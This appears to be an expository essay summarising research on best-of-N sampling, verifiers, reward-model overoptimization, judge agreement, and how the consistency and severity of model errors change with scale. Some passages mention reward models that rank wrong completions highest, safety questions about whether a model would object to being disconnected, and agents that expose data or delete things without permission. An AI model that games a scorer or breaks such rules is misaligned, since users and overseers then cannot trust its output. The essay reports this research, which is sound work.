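A verifier accepts or rejects each completion separately. For example, a programmer might run unit tests on one program after another and keep the first that passes. But a wrong program can also pass the tests.

Suppose that 2% of completions are correct, and that the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 completions, it accepts 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. An accepted completion is therefore correct with probability 20/69, or 29%. More attempts can't raise that figure, because each new attempt brings correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that a completion is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all, then *N* attempts yield a correct answer with probability

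(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted completions that are correct, which doesn't change with *N*. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one completion, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The verifier accepts something | The accepted answer is correct, out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 2% |
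| 10 | 18% | 51% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 29% |

The rarer correct completions are, the stricter a verifier has to be. To return a correct answer 95% of the time in this example, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. If only one completion in 10,000 were correct, the same verifier would return a correct answer just 9% of the time.

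A weak model often can't match a strong one by trying until its program passes the tests, because wrong programs can pass too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and ran them on much more thorough tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In many cases, even unlimited attempts would have left the weaker model less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. One typical faulty program was meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

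Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a hidden bug does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed as a loss of 4, and no accepted program as 0. At those values, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct. For all four models they compared, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even if the attempts cost nothing. Further attempts made the result worse because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so the later tries went to hard problems, where most of the programs that passed were wrong.

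These models are now old, so the figure of five is weak evidence about current ones. The limit itself follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose verifier makes mistakes.

In Iyengar's reanalysis of the same HumanEval programs, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Wrong programs by a strong model are presumably closer to being right, so a short list of tests misses more of them. This is consistent with the finding about weak models, because a strong model also writes far fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Replacing the model that writes the programs can therefore change the tests' error rate,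 so it is worth measuring again.

### When a model writes the tests

A programmer with a new problem often has no tests and may ask a model to write them. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote up to 500 programs for each task. A method called CodeT then picked one by checking how far the programs and the generated tests agreed. The study compared CodeT with the best possible choice from the same test results, and with coverage, to separate the different things that can go wrong.

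| Set of tasks | CodeT | Best possible use of the test results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |

On BigCodeBench, a perfect selection rule would have added only seven points, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the generated tests. Better tests could have added almost 19 more. On LiveCodeBench, the main problem was that most tasks had no correct program among the 500 to select.

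*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of grading errors more directly by deliberately damaging a reliable grader. A model with about a billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems 32 times each. With the undamaged grader, the system returned a correct answer to 77.2% of the problems, which was every problem for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. A grader that checked only the answer's format reached 21.3%, no better than choosing at random.

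### Why the highest score can go to a worse completion

A selector can also score each completion and keep the highest-scoring one, rather than just accept or reject each. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on completions labeled using an answer key or people's preferences. It can rank both essays and answers to arithmetic problems. Unlike with a faulty test, the result can get worse once there are enough completions to choose from.

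Suppose that 89% of completions are wrong and get low scores, 10% are correct and get high scores, and 1% are wrong but get the highest scores. A system that returns the highest-scoring of *N* completions will return a correct one if the set contains at least one correct completion and none from that 1%. The probability of this is 0.99^*N* − 0.89^*N*.

| Completions | At least one is correct | The top-scoring one is correct |
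|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 73% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 0.7% |

This scorer ranks 99% of completions properly, which is excellent by ordinary standards, but picking the highest of 500 scores makes the result depend almost entirely on the other 1%. Iyengar proves that, in general, the accuracy of the top-scoring completion approaches the share of correct completions at the very top of the scoring range.

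In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a scorer on grade-school math problems, with 100 attempted solutions per problem, each labeled by whether its final answer was right. Picking the highest-scored of 100 solutions let a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperform one with 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that scored highly. They got better results by taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

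Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of the rise and fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then picked the completion that a small scorer liked best out of *n* and looked up its "true" score. The average gain over an unselected completion followed

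gain = *d* × (α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The constants α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 completions, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. The peak was higher for larger scorers and for scorers trained on more data.

Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, the decline is gradual. If a scorer's peak came at 1,000 completions, the formula would give 95% of the peak gain at 100 completions and 91% at 60,000. So where this formula holds, a system can waste a great deal of computation before it does much harm. The decline was much steeper in my invented example because all the highest-scoring completions were wrong.

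Ordinary random error can't explain a decline in true quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread. A completion that scores 3 points above average then has an expected quality 1.5 points above average. A higher score therefore always means higher expected quality, though quality rises only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in true quality requires noise of a different shape or a systematic flaw that the highest-scoring texts share.

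### When choosing the top score is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when best-of-*N* selection is as good as any method could be with the same imperfect scorer. Let ε be the scorer's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on the model's own completions. Selection can concentrate on the completions where the scorer is most wrong. Write *q* for the model's probabilities and *Q* for the probabilities after selection. The average error on the selected completions is then

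E_*Q*[|error|] = E_*q*[(*Q*/*q*) × |error|] ≤ √(E_*q*[(*Q*/*q*)²]) × ε ≤ ε√*N*

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second uses the earlier limit *Q*/*q* ≤ *N*. If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error is 0.05, the bound is 0.1 for four completions, 0.5 for a hundred, and 1 for 400, at which point it guarantees nothing.

Too few completions are also a problem, because the set may not contain a good one. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-*N* with an ideal writer whose completions are better than the model's. Let *M* be the largest factor by which the ideal writer is likelier than the model to produce any particular completion. If *N* is at least *M*, best-of-*N* falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

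*e*^(−*N*/*M*) + ε√*N*

Drawing more completions shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best compromise is to draw about *M* × log(1/ε) completions. If *M* is small and *N* is close to this value, the shortfall is roughly proportional to ε, and no method can improve on that.

Huang and colleagues expect *M* to be very large in most real cases, because a single completion that the ideal writer favours and the model almost never writes is enough to make it large. Without a limit on *M*, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of *N*. For an error ε of 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. The best *N* also differs from prompt to prompt, and a user has no direct way to know it.

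Their alternative picks at random among the completions that score above a threshold, with a probability proportional to the margin, so a single absurdly high score can't decide the outcome. They prove that this method matches the best possible rate without a limit on *M*, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of completions grows. On grade-school mathematics with one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-*N* rose and then fell, while that of their method did not fall.

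### Models that judge answers

A language model can also judge whether a completion is right, including one it wrote itself. This works only if checking is easier than answering. Checking is easier for an equation, because the model can put the solution back in and see whether it fits. Checking may not be easier for a fact such as the year of a treaty, because a model that remembers the wrong year has nothing else to check it against.

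*The Future of Facts* (2026) surveys earlier work showing that dedicated verifiers improve results in mathematics and programming, and that models can partly predict whether their own answers are right. But in one comparison it cites, Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them. Another documents cases where models are worse at checking than at answering.

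Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to ask several of them. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% of the correct answers and 53.4% of the wrong ones. The extra verdicts barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, and on most of the problems they lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct.

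According to Iyengar's formula, with many completions to choose from, extra verdicts help on a problem if and only if they raise the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. The judges met this condition on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 64 completions, using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

The choice of selector can matter more than the number of verdicts. Selecting by a combined score from many judges and reward models gave a correct answer to 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts alone. On GPQA, the same combined score reached only 43%, below the 46–49% from a single verdict. The mathematics results could not have predicted this, so a selector needs to be tested on questions with known answers that are similar to the ones it will be used for.

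A judge can also lower the success rate by rejecting good work. An AI agent given one attempt at each of a set of software repairs fixed 32.5% of the faults. Discarding every repair that a model rated below 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace the discarded repairs.

### How much of the coverage selectors now capture

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to spend computing power, recommends reporting three numbers: coverage (how often at least one completion is correct), how often the selector picks a correct completion when there is one, and how often the returned answer is correct. Studies that report all three still find large gaps.

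Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, tested models that operate computers by looking at the screen. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction and has to name the point to click. The researchers drew eight answers from each of four models and compared them with the single answer from greedy decoding. A perfect selector choosing from the eight would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The selector they used, which picks the point closest to all the others, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

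This selector is a kind of vote, and it failed because the right answer was often in the minority. When the eight answers could have corrected the greedy one, the right location often appeared only once or twice among them, far from the main cluster. When more of the eight were right, greedy decoding was usually right already, so there was little to gain. The result doesn't rule out a better selector, since Liu and colleagues did not test one that rechecks each point against the screen.

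Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared ways of picking an answer, including two that used a trained scorer. A version of Qwen2.5-7B made 16 independent attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers. A single attempt was correct 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct for 68.9% of the problems. A majority vote gave the correct answer for 33.6% of the problems, and choosing the completion with the highest score gave it for 36.5%. A vote weighted by score did best, at 38.0%, but it found the correct answer for only 55% of the problems where at least one attempt had it.

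Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9% but left the weighted vote at about 38%. The new correct answers were mostly rare ones, and both selectors were bad at picking those.

| Correct completions among the 16 | Highest score is correct | Weighted vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one completion was correct, the weighted vote did worse than picking at random, which would succeed one time in 16, or 6.3%. Weighting by frequency makes a correct answer more likely to be chosen if it is fairly common, but less likely if it is rare. A score or a direct check is therefore better than a vote when only one or two completions are expected to be good.

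Both studies used fairly small open models. Yue and Qu found that a larger scorer raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6% on an easier set of problems, where coverage was 79.4%. Stronger selectors would probably narrow the gap between accuracy and coverage further, but none of the changes they tried nearly closed it.

### Proof checkers

Even a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. Yue and Qu took 195 problems that had been answered correctly at least once and gave GPT-5.4 one successful solution to each, without saying whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 judged that only 12 of the 195 derivations followed from the given facts, and it rejected 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. Some rejections may be too harsh, since about 12% involved details of the diagram that the written problem didn't fully specify. The solutions were also specially selected, so the figures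 don't show how often the model reasons soundly in general. Still, a selector that checks only the final number would have accepted nearly all of these faulty derivations.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances. In the formula for verifiers, *a* and *s* are then equal, the ceiling rises to 100%, and every increase in coverage produces more correct results. A checker may still reject a valid proof, for instance if it runs out of time, but this only slows the search. If it rejected half of all valid proofs, a model with a 2% success rate would need about as many attempts as a model with a 1% rate whose valid proofs were all accepted.

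The formal statement of the theorem can still be wrong. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, the model may prove something easier, and Lean will accept the proof. An expert therefore has to read the formal statement, but not the proof.

How much you can learn about the model from an accepted proof also depends on whether the attempts were independent. Brown and colleagues' attempts at formal proofs were, so the fraction that Lean accepted estimates the model's success rate. If thousands of AI agents share partial results and one of them finishes a proof, Lean's check is just as reliable, but dividing one by the number of agents doesn't give the probability that an agent working alone would have succeeded.

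### Essays, advice and other work without a checker

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify an essay or career advice. Voting fails too, because it counts matching answers and no two essays are the same. The remaining ways to choose a completion are a scorer trained on people's preferences, a model acting as judge, and a person who knows the subject.

There is much less evidence about these cases than about mathematics and programming. Gao and colleagues' experiment is among the closest, since it used a broad range of ordinary written instructions. But its "true" score came from another reward model, so it shows that text chosen for a high score from one reward model can score lower on a better one, but not whether human readers would have noticed.

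Human experts need time as well as knowledge. Reading a hundred pieces of advice at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. Experts also accept some bad completions, as tests do. If 2% of the completions are good and an expert wrongly accepts 2% of the bad ones, about half of the accepted completions are bad. The real error rate may be higher, since people disagree even on problems with definite answers. When Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve a sample of their grade-school problems after earlier rounds of correction, the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of them.

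Checking the parts of a completion that can be verified makes choosing easier. A reader may not be able to say which of ten letters of legal advice is best, but can discard those that cite a nonexistent case or miscalculate a deadline. The remaining letters have no obvious faults, so choosing among them is safer than choosing among all ten, although it doesn't guarantee good judgement.

Another way is to keep several completions instead of picking one. A doctor considering possible diagnoses, for example, may want to compare several plausible ones. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) measure how many different useful results a model gives in a fixed number of attempts. Their five tasks include diagnosing published medical cases, designing molecules and repairing security flaws in software. In four of the five, the model and settings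 that did best with one attempt were not the best with several. For molecules, Qwen3.6-27B did best with one attempt, but after 20 attempts GLM-4.7 had produced more distinct structures that met the requirements. A model that gives slightly worse but more varied answers can therefore be more useful to someone who will read them all.

Le Bronnec and Yokota chose tasks where a program could check each result, so their findings may not apply to essays. Someone asking for advice outside their own field could well find ten confident, conflicting answers harder to use than one.

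## How the spread of completions changes with model size

Whether a larger model's completions are more alike than a smaller model's depends on how one measures spread. Several measures are reasonable, and as a model improves, one can rise while another falls.

Suppose each completion passes with probability *p* and otherwise fails. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is highest at *p* = 0.5, where the next result is hardest to predict, and is close to zero for a model that nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

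Someone who plans to pick the best of many completions cares more about the gap between the typical completion and the best one. For pass/fail results, this gap is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes minus *p*, the chance that a single attempt passes. With a hundred attempts, the gap is largest when *p* is about 4.5%.

A model's error can come from variation between its completions or from a consistent mistake. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variation. On a single pass/fail problem, it equals *p* (derived below).

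| Success rate | Variance of the results | Gap between one attempt and the best of 100 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 9 points | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 85 points | 2% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 50 points | 50% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1 point | 99% |

If a larger model raises the success rate from 2% to 50%, the variance goes up and the gap narrows. If the rate rises from 50% to 99%, the variance almost disappears while error-incoherence nearly doubles. Error-incoherence is high in the last row even though a model that passes 99% of the time is very consistent. Its few failures are exceptions to what it usually does, so nearly all of its error counts as inconsistency.

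Gwern's curation ratios fell from a few hundred poems per good one with the smallest GPT-2 to about four with GPT-3. GPT-3 was much better, but it was harder to predict whether its next poem would be good.

### Coverage curves of small and large models

In their 2024 experiments, Brown and colleagues tested several families of open models, including eight sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Within a family, the curves had about the same shape, but a smaller model's curve lay further to the right. When they slid the curves sideways to meet at one point, the curves nearly overlapped along the rest of their length.

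On a logarithmic scale, a sideways shift means multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. If the shift is a factor of *m*, the smaller model needs *m* times as many attempts as the larger one to reach any given coverage. This would happen exactly if the two models' success rates were related in a certain way on every problem. One can write the usual formula for at least one success in *k* attempts as

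1 − *e*^(−λ*k*), with λ = −ln(1 − *p*)

If the larger model's λ is *m* times the smaller model's, then *k* attempts by the larger model and *mk* by the smaller one have the same chance of success. For small success rates, λ is nearly equal to *p*. If *m* = 20, for example, and the larger model solves a problem 10% of the time, the smaller model solves it about 0.53% of the time. Ten attempts by the larger model or 200 by the smaller one then have a 65% chance of solving it. The overlapping curves fit this explanation but don't prove it, because averages over many problems can overlap for other reasons.

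A smaller model can therefore match a larger one's coverage by making more attempts, in a roughly fixed ratio, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much computation each model uses per attempt. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion. On grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics and formal proofs, the smaller model always reached higher coverage for the same total computation, which suggests that it needed less than about nine times as many attempts to match the larger model. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always reached higher coverage for the same computation. These comparisons measure only coverage, not whether anyone could pick out the correct completion.

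The most extreme case was Pythia-160M, which solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The experiment checked only final answers, so many of the successes with 10,000 attempts could be lucky guesses rather than signs that a very small model can do a good deal of mathematics. Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found over 90% of it sound. But that working came from a Llama model 50 times the size of Pythia-160M, so it is little help in judging whether Pythia's correct answers were guesses.

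Guessing is much less likely to produce a working program than a correct number, and the Pythia models' attempts at CodeContests all failed. Size doesn't explain the failure, because Gemma-2B has a sixth of the parameters of the largest Pythia model, and the share of problems it solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1% with more attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. If so, neither more attempts nor more parameters made up for the lack of code within the range they tested. An exchange rate between attempts and size is useful only when the smaller model has a realistic chance of success.

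nost had taken a similar view of size in 2021, arguing that larger models mostly make existing abilities more reliable. As a test, nost gave GPT-2 models of several sizes a list of American presidents and looked at how highly each model ranked the correct next name. The smaller models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten likeliest. Repeated sampling would therefore often have found it.

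nost later added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some scores jumping suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Such jumps can still come from gradual improvement, since small gains at each token compound over a long task.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Coverage curves show how often a model succeeds but not whether its failures resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their method uses a standard identity from statistics:

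error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if none is.

For a single pass/fail problem, the average result is *p* and the target is 1, so

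1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the error, and the last term is the variance. The variance divided by the error is *p*, which is why that ratio matched *p* in the earlier table.

Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions can differ from one another, so the measure must also account for which wrong option a model picks. Suppose a model never picks the correct option out of four, and the error is the squared distance between its answer and the correct one. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it always picks the same wrong option and one-third if it spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. For their main results on such questions, Hägele and colleagues used relative entropy instead of squared distance, and asked the leading models for a probability for each option. Other scoring rules gave similar patterns.

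The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in mid-2025 but are now old, and Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

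Each question had at least 30 completions. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three completions for each set, so some of the measured variance comes from changing the prompt and not from resampling. In a check with 100 completions per question, the overall averages stabilized after about 30 completions, though estimates for individual questions may need more.

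### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

On every task, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's completions into a shorter and a longer half. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

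This would make sense if small differences between completions build up as the text grows. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, had a different effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to correct its mistakes, but they did not test the cause of either effect.

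*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an alternative explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If both halves had the same accuracy on each question, pass/fail scoring would give them the same error-incoherence. The difference on the multiple-choice tests must therefore come from something else, perhaps more scattered wrong answers, more variation in the stated probabilities, or successes that fell on different questions. The link between length and inconsistency still seems solid, but it isn't clear that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

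### Easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

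The researchers traced the difference to variance. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups as the models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there. Results were broadly similar on GPQA and for Gemma 3, another open family. Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

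Two other parts of the study point towards larger or more intelligent systems being less consistent, but they provide less evidence about completions of one prompt. In one, the researchers trained tiny networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. But the networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated draws. The other was an earlier survey in which 11 people ranked machines, animals, people and organisations. One group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those that the other group ranked as more intelligent, but these rankings are evidence about people's impressions.

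### How both trends can arise

An example with pass/fail scoring shows how larger models' errors could become more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, with the same success rate *p* on nine of them, and never solves the tenth. The total error, which equals the expected number of wrong answers, is 9(1 − *p*) + 1, and the variance is 9*p*(1 − *p*).

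| Success rate on the nine | Expected wrong answers | Part from consistent mistakes | Part from inconsistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.82 | 9.64 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 20% | 8.20 | 6.76 | 1.44 | 18% |
| 50% | 5.50 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 41% |
| 76% | 3.16 | 1.52 | 1.64 | 52% |
| 99% | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 8% |

If the nine questions are easy, a larger model might raise the success rate on them from 50% to 99%. The unsolved question then causes nearly all the remaining error, and error-incoherence falls from 41% to 8%. If the nine questions are hard, a larger model might raise the rate from 2% to 20%. The smaller model fails almost every time, which counts as consistency, but the larger one sometimes succeeds, so error-incoherence rises from 2% to 18%. The larger model is better in both cases, and only the success rate has changed.

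The step from 50% to 76% most closely matches what happened on Qwen3's hardest questions. Both parts of the error shrink, but the inconsistent part shrinks more slowly, so its share of the error grows.

Error-incoherence falls at the top of the range only because of the tenth question. Without that question, it would equal *p* and rise from 50% to 99%. A model might always fail a question because the answer key is wrong, so one bad entry in the key could make a very accurate model's errors look consistent. Hägele and colleagues assume in their calculations that the keys have no such errors.

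Error-incoherence also poorly predicts whether more attempts would help. At a success rate of 2%, inconsistency accounts for only 2% of the error in this example, but a hundred attempts per question would produce at least one correct answer to an average of 7.8 of the ten questions. A reliable verifier could then find those answers.

### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether combining answers makes a model more consistent. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Statistical theory predicts this for independent answers, because averaging partly cancels their random deviations but doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

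If bias and variance contribute equally to the error of a single answer, averaging 32 answers removes almost half of the total error. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, falls from 50% to about 3%, so nearly all the remaining error is consistent. A product that averages several answers before replying may therefore seem much steadier than its underlying model.

Averaging moves the result towards the model's usual answer, whereas best-of-*N* selection can return an unusual one. Averaging is also hard to use for an agent that acts in the world, since the agent often can't undo an action and try again.

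### Criticism of the study

The measure requires a known target, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, so Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that it can't easily cover open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They did analyse free-form answers to the safety questions by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Those answers also tended to vary more when the model reasoned for longer, but without a correct answer they could not calculate a bias to compare with the variance.

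RobertM (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper's results on size were mixed at best and that its summary emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent. For Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

RobertM also objected that a ratio doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In ordinary English, an incoherent person can't reason or stick to a plan, but a model with a high share of variance in its error may still be able to do both.

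One of the researchers conceded in reply that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the paper but agreed that the accompanying blog post had been sloppy. He described the relationship with size as complex and the relationship with task length as extremely robust. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the link between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fairly describes the data. The study is good evidence that size alone doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, but weak evidence that it makes them less consistent.

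Some variation is also useful. A commenter on RobertM's essay pointed out that choosing at random is the best strategy in many games, and that a writer looking for ideas would have little use for a model that always gave the same idea. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single number combines failures with different causes, which may need different remedies.

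### Whether rarer failures are also milder

None of these measures shows how bad a failure is. In 2021, nost predicted that larger models would write sensibly for longer before failing, but would then "fall exactly as hard". For example, nost expected GPT-4 to still write stories in which a dead character turned up alive, only a little less often.

nost compared this to a well-known effect in mathematics. A square wave jumps back and forth between two values, and one can approximate it by adding together many smooth waves. The sum overshoots next to each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. If language models behaved like this, scale would shrink the bad stretches of text without making the worst of them any better.

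The first half of the prediction has held up. Newer models fail far less often on the tasks from 2021. The second half is harder to check, because most tests count all wrong answers equally. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is an exception. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open models and had other language models score the answers from 0, for a correct answer, to 4, for an invented answer stated confidently. Three people also scored a sample of 519 answers.

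Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If *N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, then above some cutoff

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* × *m*

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Every additional point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^*b*, so a small *b* means that a large share of the serious errors are very serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B gave wrong answers equally often, 58.6% of the time. But each extra point of severity divided the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

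Among models that use all their parameters for every token, larger ones tended to have a smaller *b*. The rank correlation between size and *b* was −0.56 using the language models' scores and −0.86 using the human scores. Wang concludes that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher share of their errors are severe inventions. If so, nost's prediction was, if anything, too optimistic.

However, this result depends heavily on the cutoff. When Wang included errors of every severity, the correlation with size reversed to +0.79. With the same lowest cutoff for every model, *b* depends only on the average severity of the errors, so the larger models' errors were milder on average. The two results are compatible if larger models still make a few very severe errors but their typical error is less serious. The original correlation also shrank to −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance,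 when Wang adjusted for how often each model was wrong.

Wang's study used greedy decoding and one answer per question, so it can't show how the severity of errors varies between completions of the same prompt. It also left out reasoning models and the leading commercial ones. It is therefore only modest evidence that the worst errors stay just as bad as models grow.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models, including leading commercial ones, on two sets of tasks. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out the tasks by taking actions. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent, but more robust, safer and better at judging when they were likely to fail.

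One of the consistency scores averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. For a single task this equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the score falls as the variance of the pass/fail results, *p*(1 − *p*), rises. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If a larger model raises the success rate on a hard task from 2% to 20%, the score for that task falls from 0.92 to 0.36. Larger models could therefore be less consistent partly because they sometimes solve tasks that smaller models never solved.

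High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If its average success rate is 90%, its consistency score can't be lower than 0.64, whereas at 50% the score could be anything from 0 to 1.

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules, such as exposing personal data or deleting something without permission. They measured how often an agent broke a rule and how severe the violations were, and their safety score is 1 minus the product of the two. The score can improve because violations become rarer even if they stay just as severe, so a better score for larger models doesn't refute nost. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

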